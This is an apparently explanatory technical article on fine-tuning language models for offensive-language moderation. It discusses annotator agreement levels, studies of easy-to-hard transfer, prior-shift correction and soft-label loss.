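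A run on 600 tweets from each level would have answered the question with little effort. If Llama had reached 80% or more, the improvement would have come from the variety of the tweets, whereas a result near 76% would have pointed to the larger number of tweets. The reverse test, training on 5,400 tweets with only weak agreement, is impossible with MD-Agreement because it contains only 3,062 such tweets.

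A larger training set does not always help. In the 2021 study, adding 900 weak-agreement tweets to 900 unanimous ones lowered BERT's F1 from 0.746 to 0.723, and training on all 2,700 tweets gave 0.745, no better than the 900 unanimous ones alone. In the later study, adding weak-agreement tweets to unanimous ones raised accuracy by 3.5 points on Llama and 2.0 points on Qwen. Newer models seem better able to use disputed tweets, or at least less easily harmed by them, although the two studies differ in class balance, number of tweets and scoring.

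The three pairs give the fairest comparison because they are the same size. On Llama, the pair with mild and weak agreement beat the two pairs that include unanimous tweets by 2.3 and 3.2 points. A model fine-tuned without unanimous tweets classified 95.2% of the unanimous test tweets correctly, ten points more than the starting model and more than either model trained on a pair that included unanimous tweets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on clear cases protects accuracy on clear test cases. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that learning from disagreement is valuable.

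On Qwen, however, the pair of mild and weak agreement came last, at 81.88% against 82.17% and 82.30% for the other two pairs. Those gaps are well within sampling error, so the Qwen results are no reason to prefer any of the pairs. The advantage of mild and weak agreement on Llama may be real, but a developer shouldn't expect it to carry over to another model.

### Matching the annotators' uncertainty

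On tweets with weak annotator agreement, accuracy scores between 54% and 64% do little to distinguish a good model from a poor one. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right on 54.9% of these tweets in the test set, slightly more often than the starting model. An annotator picked at random from the five would agree with a three-to-two majority 60% of the time.

For this reason, Lu and colleagues also measured whether the model was uncertain about the same tweets as the annotators. They asked it about every tweet five times, at temperatures from 0 to 1 (a higher temperature makes the choice of the next token more random), and took the share of "yes" answers as its confidence that the tweet was offensive. If $\hat{y}_i$ is that share for tweet $i$ and $y_i$ is the share of annotators who called it offensive, the mean squared error over $m$ tweets is

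$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2.$$

Suppose three of five annotators called a tweet offensive, so that $y_i = 0.6$. A model's squared error is 0.16 if it answers "yes" all five times, 0.36 if it answers "no" all five times, and zero if it answers "yes" three times. Lower errors are better in the table for Llama.

| Training tweets | All test tweets | Unanimous | Mild | Weak |
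|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.1856 | 0.1350 | 0.2167 | 0.2288 |
| Unanimous only | 0.1671 | 0.1064 | 0.1919 | 0.2366 |
| Mild only | 0.1552 | 0.0898 | 0.1815 | 0.2291 |
| Weak only | 0.1348 | 0.1020 | 0.1537 | 0.1665 |
| Unanimous and mild | 0.1340 | 0.0643 | 0.1582 | 0.2232 |
| Unanimous and weak | 0.1292 | 0.0641 | 0.1503 | 0.2138 |
| Mild and weak | 0.1075 | 0.0404 | 0.1160 | 0.1978 |
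| All three | 0.1106 | 0.0379 | 0.1186 | 0.2150 |

On weak-agreement tweets, the model trained only on such tweets matches the annotators' uncertainty best by a wide margin, although its accuracy on them is the lowest of all the fine-tuned models. A model that always gives the same answer to a tweet has an error of 0.16 on each weak-agreement tweet it gets right and 0.36 on each one it gets wrong, so at an accuracy of 56.31% its mean error would be 0.247. The actual mean error is much lower, at 0.1665, because the model often gave different answers to the same tweet. The model trained on mild agreement would have had a mean error of 0.241 if its answers had never varied, which is close to its actual 0.2291.

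Fine-tuning on similar tweets with opposite labels probably trained the model to treat both "yes" and "no" as plausible. This is somewhat useful because a moderation team could have a person review posts that get inconsistent answers. But a model can also get a low squared error on disputed tweets by hedging on all of them. If it answered "yes" three times out of five to every weak-agreement tweet, its error would be only about 0.02, even though it wouldn't distinguish between any of them.

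The unanimous column helps to rule out the worst version of this. A model that was always fully confident would have a squared error equal to its error rate, which is 0.135 on these tweets for the model trained on weak agreement. That model's squared error was 0.1020, so it was less than fully confident on some of the tweets it got wrong, which lowered its error. But training on mild and weak agreement together gave a lower squared error over the whole test set, with much higher accuracy, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to train only on the most disputed tweets.

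### Few-shot prompts and another dataset

Lu and colleagues also tested prompts with two worked examples from the same agreement level, one offensive tweet and one inoffensive. This few-shot method can't cause forgetting because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-4o's score rose from 80.11% zero-shot to 80.93% with unanimous examples, 81.26% with mild ones and 81.22% with weak ones. On Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the model they fine-tuned, weak-agreement examples gave clearly the best result, 82.56% compared with 77.92% for unanimous ones. Tweets with weak agreement can apparently be very good prompt examples, but we can infer little from this result about how training on 1,800 of them affects a model's weights.

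On GPT-4o, pairs of agreement levels again did better than single levels, but again contained twice as many examples. Mild and weak agreement together were the worst pair, at 82.07% compared with 83.74% and 83.87% for the others, although they had been the best pair for fine-tuning Llama. All three levels together, with six examples, gave 83.51%, so the two extra examples brought no gain over the two better pairs.

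To see whether the effects of fine-tuning carried over to other data, the researchers tested the single-level Llama models on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a separate collection of posts. The starting model had an accuracy of 58.87%. Accuracy was 59.19% after training on tweets with unanimous agreement, 59.35% with mild agreement and 59.05% with weak agreement. (The published table labels all three rows as unanimous, but they can be identified by their scores on MD-Agreement.) None of the training sets made much difference, and none pushed the model below its starting accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that mild agreement generalises best, but a range of 0.3 points hardly supports a ranking.

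However, detecting implicit hate is still a moderation task with the same kind of yes-or-no answer. Lu and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned models on general knowledge, reasoning, coding or ordinary instructions, so their scores would not show whether the models had become worse at any of these.

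## Training on one difficulty level and testing on the others

Training on disputed tweets did not lower Llama's measured accuracy on clear ones, but that result comes from one task with only three levels of agreement. Other researchers have sorted questions by difficulty, trained a model on one part of the range and tested it on the rest. Their conclusions conflict. Some report that hard questions are the best training data, and others that easy ones are nearly as good. In the experiment with the most difficulty levels, training on questions from one end of the scale helped little at the other end, and training on hard questions sometimes lowered a model's accuracy on easy ones below its starting point.

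### Ambiguous subsets in 2020

Swayamdipta and colleagues chose smaller training sets using their data maps, which record how a model's predictions change during training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on a third of a dataset at a time. In each of WinoGrande's 40,399 training examples, the model must choose which of two options fills the gap in a sentence. In QNLI, it must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They also tested each task's models on data from another source. For WinoGrande they used older commonsense puzzles, and for QNLI they used passages with distracting sentences added. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

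| Training data | WinoGrande | Outside test | QNLI | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4 | 83.9 | – | – |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored almost as high as one trained on the whole dataset, and 5.4 points higher than one trained on a random third. It also scored best on both outside tests. Training on the examples that were easiest for the model gave worse results than training on random ones.

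Training on ambiguous examples only worked with enough data. RoBERTa learned WinoGrande well from the most ambiguous 25% or more of the dataset, which is at least 10,100 examples. At 17%, about 6,900 examples, it did no better than guessing, even after restarts. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because random subsets worked until they shrank to 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset, roughly 690 examples, with easy-to-learn ones fixed the problem. On WinoGrande, the model then beat one trained on a random subset, but it did no better than that model on the outside test. Swapping in too many easy examples lowered accuracy again.

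RoBERTa can't do WinoGrande before fine-tuning, so it had nothing to forget. The easy examples helped it start learning, which isn't evidence that clear cases prevent forgetting. An instruction-tuned model can already answer many easy questions, so it may not need easy examples to start learning. The scores are also a poor measure of accuracy on easy questions after training on ambiguous ones, because they cover whole test sets and WinoGrande's official test questions had been filtered to remove those a simple classifier can predict.

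The advantage of ambiguous examples did not hold everywhere either. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks from scratch to translate sentences into formal expressions, then tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. On one dataset, COGS, training on the hard-to-learn third gave an accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 42.5% for all the data and 18.7% for a random third. Training on the ambiguous third gave 3.3%, and training on the easy third gave zero. A program generated these examples, so the hard-to-learn third had none of the annotation errors that are common among hard-to-learn examples in crowdsourced data, which may be why it was so much more useful here.

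Adding easy examples gave mixed results. On the CFQ dataset, networks trained on half the data reached 42.5% with hard examples alone and 35.9% with a mixture of hard and easy ones. With two other ways of measuring confidence, the mixture scored slightly higher.

### Ten levels of difficulty

In a study published in November 2025, Kordi and colleagues tested models that already had the relevant abilities. They sorted each of six benchmarks into ten bins by Rasch difficulty, then fine-tuned all the weights of an instruction-tuned model on one bin for five epochs and tested it on the other nine. They did this for every bin with four Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion weights) and three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion).

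For every pair of bins, they subtracted the zero-shot accuracy from the accuracy after training, so a negative result means forgetting.

Gains were largest on bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions below the zero-shot score. Training on easy questions could also lower accuracy on hard ones below zero-shot if the gap in difficulty was large enough.

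The pattern varied by dataset and model family. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, training on any bin barely changed performance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen models improved moderately on bins they weren't trained on, while Llama models did not improve on most of them.

This design is better suited to detecting forgetting than most because it includes both zero-shot scores and matched runs on other difficulty levels. But many of the bins are small. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the bin sizes, give the approximate number of weight updates in a run, with eight examples per update, and the standard error of a bin's score when accuracy is near 50%.

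| Benchmark | Questions per bin | Weight updates | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 1,203 | 750 | 1.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 525 | 330 | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 132 | 80 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 132 | 80 | 4.4 |
| ARC (school science) | 117 | 75 | 4.6 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 76 | 50 | 5.7 |

A change of four or five points in a single pair of bins means little on the smaller benchmarks. The finding is credible because the same broad pattern recurs across many pairs and models. Kordi and colleagues also tried two benchmarks with fewer than 55 questions per bin, where the models showed no meaningful sign of learning.

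Losses on easy questions are also easy to misread, because a model that starts at 95% on the easiest bin can gain at most five percentage points but could lose many more. Any training that adds a few random mistakes will lower accuracy there, while the same disruption might go unnoticed on the hardest bin. The fair comparison is therefore between models trained on different bins and tested on the same easy questions.

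Bins can also differ in the kinds of tasks they contain. BBH combines 23 tasks, and some are probably much harder for models than others. If so, its hardest bin would contain different kinds of tasks from its easiest, and worse performance on easy questions after training on hard ones would partly reflect the change in tasks. A moderation team that trains on disputed posts faces a smaller version of this problem, since disputed posts may contain more sarcasm and fewer slurs.

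In the MATH runs, every model fell well below its zero-shot accuracy when Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the solutions supplied with the dataset. They avoided this drop by replacing those solutions, where they could, with correct ones that Qwen or Llama models had written. The questions and their difficulty stayed the same, which suggests that the way an answer is written can cause forgetting on its own.

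### Learning from easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They asked how much of the benefit of hard training data a developer could get from easy data. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, uses three accuracies on the same hard test questions:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{zero-shot}}}.$$

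Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions usually achieved 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard questions did, across four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For example, if a model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions achieved 8 of the 10 points of improvement, or 80%.

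The main results come from Llama-2-70b with eight or ten worked examples in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. On ARC, with difficulty defined by school grade, easy examples recovered 96% of the gap, plus or minus 10 points. The margin was plus or minus 59 points for college-level science. For the general-knowledge questions, the estimate was 72%, plus or minus 93 points.

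The model was also fine-tuned with QLoRA, and recovery stayed between 70% and 100% on all four datasets except GSM8K. But each run used only 160 examples and about 12 weight updates, which is light training compared with five epochs on a thousand questions.

Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the training and test questions differed more in difficulty. When they tested the model on college-level science, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. This agrees with the results from the ten bins more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. For easy test questions, training on hard examples worked better on some datasets and training on easy examples worked better on others.

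In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on competition mathematics problems, using either the easy levels (1 to 3) alone or all five levels. A model with 34 billion weights solved 32.2% of a mixed test after training on the easy levels and 35.4% after training on all five. But adding the hard levels (4 and 5) also more than doubled the number of competition problems used in training, since those levels make up over half of the collection.

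Scores by level are available for a smaller model with 7 billion weights. The version trained on all levels solved 51.7% of easy problems and 13.7% of hard ones, compared with 44.1% and 14.9% for the version trained only on easy problems. Including hard problems therefore went along with better results on easy problems but no visible improvement on hard ones. This is encouraging about training on hard data as part of a mixture, but none of the fine-tuned models in the comparison had trained on hard problems alone.

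In the more successful part of the study, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores proposed solutions, using only easy problems. They then used it to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way on problems of all levels reached 53.8% on easy problems and 16.0% on hard ones, slightly better than with supervised training on solutions to problems of every level.

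### Practising on hard problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, also used reinforcement learning and reached the conclusion in their title. They had each model attempt every training problem several times and counted its successes. They then trained the model on the 10% of problems it solved least often, the 10% it solved most often, a middle 10% or a random 10%. The table shows the gains on the GSM8K test set, in percentage points.

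| Model | Easiest 10% | Middle 10% | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results in every row, but it beat training on random problems by about one to five points. Most of the difference in results comes from the weak results from easy problems, which the training algorithm explains.

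Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each problem and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It then subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ from each reward, and the difference, $r_i - \bar{r}$, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets $+0.75$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25$. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

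For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The useful problems are the ones a model sometimes gets right, because its answers to them are likely to include both correct and incorrect ones. With eight answers, the chance of getting both is 94% for a problem the model solves 30% of the time, but only 15% for one it solves 2% or 98% of the time.

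Pikus and colleagues measured how often a group contained both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34.1% of training steps on the hardest problems and 3.7% on the easiest. In a run of 1,000 steps on the easiest problems, the model could therefore learn from its successes and failures in fewer than 40. Llama-3.1-8B started much weaker, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results 20.9% of the time, and training on them helped almost as much as training on the hardest.

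These scores cover the whole test set, so a large overall gain could hide a loss on easy problems. Another of their experiments limits how large that loss could be. They trained Phi-4 only on GSM8K problems that it had solved less than a quarter of the time (343 out of 1,000), and it then scored 92% on the test set. If the test set has the same proportion of such problems, the model must have solved at least 88% of the others, even if it solved every hard one. That would rule out a collapse on easier problems, but not a modest decline.

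If hard problems help because a model sometimes solves them, they should stop helping when it almost never does. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, found this with small Qwen2.5 models. They used GRPO to train the models on competition mathematics, with either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% after training on the easier levels and 18.7% after training on all five. The difference was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters (38.4% and 36.6%) and almost disappeared at 3 billion (46.9% and 47.0%).

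The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse even on hard problems when its training included them. It solved 12.5% of level 5 problems after training on all levels and 14.9% after training on only the easier ones. Training on a random sample of all levels, cut to the size of the easier set, gave even lower accuracy, so the longer training does not explain the gap. For the largest model, however, including hard problems raised accuracy on level 1, the easiest, from 70.9% to 75.8%. Yadav and colleagues compare two ways of training rather than a model before and after training, so their results show smaller gains but do not establish forgetting.

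### Why the findings disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are next to each other.

| Study | Training | Who or what rated difficulty | Levels | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | Supervised | Thousands of models | 10 | Each level against zero-shot, on the other levels |
| Hase and colleagues | Prompt examples, some supervised | Mostly people and simple counts | 2 or 3 | Easy against hard data, on hard questions |
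| Sun and colleagues | Supervised and reinforcement | The problem set's own levels | 2 | Easy levels against all levels |
| Pikus and colleagues | Reinforcement | The starting model | 3, plus random | Hard against other data, on the whole test |

Only Kordi and colleagues examined how supervised training on hard questions alone changes performance on easy ones relative to the starting model. The other studies' findings are compatible with theirs.

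Kordi and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to the difficulty measure. Human ratings barely match how hard questions are for models, so a "hard" set chosen by school grade will contain many questions that are easy for a model. Training on it resembles training on a mixture, which makes transfer look better than it is. This could plausibly explain most of Hase and colleagues' results, although they got similar results with one measure based on models' own predictions. It can't explain the results of Pikus and colleagues, who used the starting model to measure difficulty. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the field has no universally accepted rigorous definition of difficulty.

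The number of levels matters because grouping questions too broadly can hide forgetting. Suppose training on hard questions changes accuracy by −6, 0 and +6 points on the three easiest of ten bins. Pooling those bins into one easy group would show no change, hiding the loss on the easiest questions. A study with two or three levels also compares levels that are closer together on average, and transfer is strongest between close levels.

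The training method probably explains most of the difference between Kordi and colleagues' results and those of Pikus and colleagues. In supervised fine-tuning, a hard question comes with an answer to which the model assigns low probability, and training raises that probability. In GRPO, the model learns only from answers it generated, and a problem that is far too hard gives no training signal in most groups of sampled answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. After training on easy planning problems, every method it tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on hard ones, and GRPO did best.

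The difficulty of the training problems seems to matter less when a model trains on answers it generated itself. In on-policy distillation, a model generates answers and is trained to bring its probabilities for each token closer to those of a stronger teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compares distillation on grade-school word problems with distillation on extremely hard mathematics. The final average scores were less than two points apart. Training on a more varied mixture of problems usually scored higher than either.

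### The amount of hard data

Dataset size is another explanation, which earlier studies left mostly unexplored. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied size and difficulty together in supervised fine-tuning, measuring difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For any given number of examples, accuracy was highest at an intermediate difficulty, and this optimum shifted towards harder problems as the training set grew. Removing the longest tenth of solutions improved accuracy when the training set was small but reduced it when the set was large.

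To find out why, they used artificial word problems in which they could set the exact number of arithmetic operations. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned it on problems that all had the same number of operations. They tested the fine-tuned model on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

Fine-tuning on fairly easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems and reduced it on harder ones. Fine-tuning on too few very hard problems reduced accuracy at every problem length, including lengths the model had learned before. This is the clearest case so far of forgetting after training on hard examples alone. The model had fitted its training problems, so incomplete training was not the cause. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had failed to learn anything general from so few hard problems and lost earlier abilities in the process. With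 more hard training problems, accuracy on hard test problems began to improve.

The experiment used only 50 test problems per length, so the score for any one length could easily be off by several points. A decline at every length is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also found that a stronger starting model could benefit from harder problems, so no fixed level of difficulty is harmful to all models.

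This helps explain the ten-bin results. Most of the bins held between 76 and 525 questions, and Liu and colleagues would expect a small set of very hard questions to cause damage. Developers cannot take a safe number of examples from this finding, because the artificial problems need long chains of arithmetic. The training set size at which hard examples become useful is probably quite different when the task is to give a one-word verdict on a post.

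### Questions with one right answer

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with definite answers, and Kordi and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to domains where reliable labels are hard to obtain. Offensive language is one such domain, and its differences from mathematics have opposing effects.

A hard mathematics problem usually needs more steps or rarer knowledge than an easy one, but a disputed post doesn't necessarily need more of either than a clear one, since much of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. The skills needed for disputed and clear posts may therefore overlap heavily, which would make transfer easier. Llama's small gain on unanimous tweets after training on the most disputed ones is consistent with this.

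However, the labels of disputed posts are less reliable. Hase and colleagues tested this situation by mislabelling training questions, hard ones twice as often as easy ones. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and tested it on college-level science. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results even on the hard test. The gap in reliability between a three-to-two majority and a unanimous vote is probably even wider, so a team that wants better decisions on disputed posts might benefit from labelling some clear ones.

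Repeating the ten-bin experiment on moderation data would need many more than five annotators per post. Twenty would give eleven levels of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. Each level would also need at least several hundred test posts, because a drop of two or three points on clear posts would be hard to detect with fewer.

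## How the labels of an ambiguous subset shift the decision rule

A fine-tuned model can misclassify more of the clear posts without having lost any knowledge. The software flags a post whenever "yes" has a probability above 0.5, so if training raises that probability for every post, some harmless posts will be flagged, even if the model still ranks posts by offensiveness as well as it did before. Training on an ambiguous subset could cause this shift because offensive posts are more common in it than in ordinary traffic. Majority labels may add to the shift because they record a close vote the same way as a unanimous one.

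### The share of offensive tweets at each agreement level

In MD-Agreement, the share of tweets with the majority label "offensive" rises as agreement falls. The table uses Lu and colleagues' counts for their training and test sets.

| Agreement | Training tweets | Of these, offensive | Offensive share, training | Offensive share, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2,778 | 475 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
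| Mild | 1,930 | 635 | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| Weak | 1,884 | 852 | 45.2% | 45.1% |
| All | 6,592 | 1,962 | 29.8% | 33.3% |

Three-to-two splits mostly come from posts that divide people almost evenly, and on such posts a one-vote majority for "offensive" is about as likely as one against. A subset of close votes therefore tends towards an even class balance, whatever the balance of the full data.

Other datasets show the same tendency. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. The majority label was "sexist" for 37% of the comments on which all three agreed and 53% of those on which they disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed about 68% of offensive posts and 36% of normal ones in HateXplain,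 a collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

Lu and colleagues do not report the class balance of the 1,800 tweets they drew from each agreement level, but their counts put limits on it. The weak-agreement sample contains all but 84 of the available tweets, so between 43% and 47% of it must be offensive. The unanimous sample can be at most 26% offensive, because only 475 of the available tweets are, and a random draw would give about 17%. The three training sets therefore differed in class balance as well as in agreement.

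### Correcting for a change in class balance

Prior shift, also called label shift, is a change in how common each class is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a classifier trained before the outbreak should give different results because more people now have the disease.

The size of the adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the share of offensive posts in the training data and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ the share among the posts the model will classify. In the training data, the odds that a text $x$ is offensive are

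$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(\text{off} \mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{not} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{off})}{p(x \mid \text{not})} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}.$$

The fraction $p(x \mid \text{off})/p(x \mid \text{not})$ compares how common the text is among offensive posts and among inoffensive ones. If it is the same in both collections, only the class odds change, and

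$$\text{odds}_{\text{use}}(x) = \text{odds}_{\text{train}}(x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}.$$

Suppose a model trained on the weak-agreement tweets gives a tweet a 0.60 probability of being offensive, which is odds of 1.5. The odds of the offensive class are 852/1,032 = 0.826 in the model's training data and 1,962/4,630 = 0.424 in the full training set, so correcting for the difference multiplies the tweet's odds by 0.513. This lowers the odds to 0.77 and the probability to about 0.43, so the tweet is no longer classified as offensive. The same correction changes the label of every tweet scored between 0.50 and 0.66. If the model were used only on tweets like the unanimous ones, of which 17% are offensive, a tweet would need a score above 0.80 to be more likely offensive than not.

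The correction multiplies the odds of every post by the same number, so it never changes their order. Developers can therefore tell a shifted decision rule from lost knowledge by measuring how often the model scores a random offensive post above a random inoffensive one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC), before and after fine-tuning. If accuracy on clear posts has dropped but the AUC has not, moving the threshold should recover most of the loss without retraining.

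The arithmetic also assumes that a score of 0.60 means a 60% chance under the training balance. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating.

### Why selecting for disagreement breaks the correction

The correction assumes that each class looks the same in both collections. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives resampling by class as an example of prior shift. If a developer discards half of the inoffensive posts at random, the class shares change, but the remaining inoffensive posts look like the discarded ones.

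Selecting disputed posts changes what both classes look like. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports that a manual reading of the weak-agreement tweets in MD-Agreement found many rhetorical questions, outbursts of anger at nobody in particular, and remarks that make no sense without the tweet they answer. Direct insults are more typical of the tweets that annotators unanimously found offensive.

A manual review of disputed tweets, cited by Lu and colleagues, found swearing in 37% of the offensive tweets and 12% of the inoffensive ones. Swearing therefore only triples the odds that a disputed tweet is offensive. It is probably a much stronger sign of offensiveness in ordinary traffic, where the offensive class also includes plain abuse. If a model learns from the disputed tweets to give swearing too little weight, multiplying all its predicted odds by one number won't correct the error.

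An idealised case shows that the correction can even point the wrong way. Suppose every annotator independently calls a particular post offensive with probability $q$. If five annotators split three to two, the probability that the majority said "offensive" is

$$\frac{q^3(1-q)^2}{q^3(1-q)^2 + q^2(1-q)^3} = q.$$

The table compares this with the probability that the same post gets an "offensive" label when there is no selection by agreement and when only unanimous votes count.

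| $q$ | Three-to-two votes only | Any vote | Unanimous votes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

A model that had perfectly learned the probabilities for three-to-two votes would give ordinary posts scores too close to 0.5, but never on the wrong side of it. Its score of 0.60 should rise to 0.68, but the prior-shift correction lowers it to 0.43, making a correct verdict wrong.

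Real models fall somewhere between these cases. They can't compute $q$ for every post, and when a text contains little evidence, their predictions tend to follow how common each answer was in training. Class balance probably matters most for those posts. Since a developer can't know in advance how far the formula applies, it is safer to choose the threshold on a validation set with the ordinary mix of posts.

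### Whether class balance explains the tweet results

Class balance could explain why Llama gained less from weak-agreement tweets, because the starting model already labelled too many tweets offensive. Lu and colleagues found that the models they prompted were biased towards "offensive" and were only 45.77% accurate on inoffensive tweets with weak agreement. Llama-3-8B's zero-shot accuracy and F1 on the full collection imply that it labelled about half of all tweets offensive, while the majority of annotators labelled 31% offensive.

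Such a model can improve a lot just by learning to label fewer tweets offensive, but a training set that is 45% offensive does little to teach this. The mild-agreement tweets were 33% offensive, almost exactly the share in the test set, and training on them gave the best result of the three.

Class balance may have contributed to Llama's smaller gain from the weak-agreement tweets, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The unanimous tweets, 17% of which were offensive, were further from the test set's balance than the weak-agreement tweets were, yet training on them gave higher accuracy. The model trained on weak-agreement tweets came last even on the weak-agreement test tweets, where its training data had exactly the right class balance. Qwen, fine-tuned on the same tweets, showed almost no difference between the agreement levels. In the 2021 experiments with BERT, half the tweets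 at every level were offensive, and weak agreement was again the worst training set. Lu and colleagues could test the class-balance explanation by publishing the share of tweets that each fine-tuned model flagged.

Models with similar overall scores can make opposite errors. Bazaid and Zubiaga prompted GPT-5.6 Terra with the annotators' definition of sexism, and it wrongly flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Arabic encoders (smaller BERT-type models) that they fine-tuned on the comments missed implicit sexism instead. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.799, and the better encoder had 0.771. Macro-F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. A training set that is 45% offensive might correct a model that misses too much but do nothing for one that flags too much,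 so developers need to count false alarms and misses separately before choosing a balance.

### What the loss rewards after a three-to-two vote

Suppose three of five annotators called a post offensive. Training on the hard label minimises $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for "offensive". Training on the soft label also counts the minority. If $s$ is the share of annotators who chose "offensive", here 0.6, the loss is

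$$L_{\text{soft}} = -s \ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p).$$

Its derivative, $-s/p + (1-s)/(1-p)$, is zero when $p = s$, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the annotators' share.

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

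With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, so training always pushes the model toward more confidence. A soft label of 0.6 for "yes" prevents this, because a predicted probability of 0.99 then gives a much higher loss than one of 0.50. If the fine-tuning software accepts only one answer per example, a developer can get the same effect by entering the post five times, three times with "yes" and twice with "no".

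*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a contest whose datasets included MD-Agreement, also scored its entries this way. Its main measure was cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution, because the organisers could not assume that subjective questions have a true answer.

Hard labels don't necessarily make a model overconfident. If it sees many similar posts and 60% of them are labelled offensive, its average loss is again lowest when it gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6. But a large model that goes over a small training set many times can memorise the single hard label of each post, and the probability it gives that label can then approach 1. Llama doesn't seem to have memorised its training labels to that extent after training on weak-agreement tweets, since it often gave different answers to the same disputed tweet.

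### Experiments with soft labels

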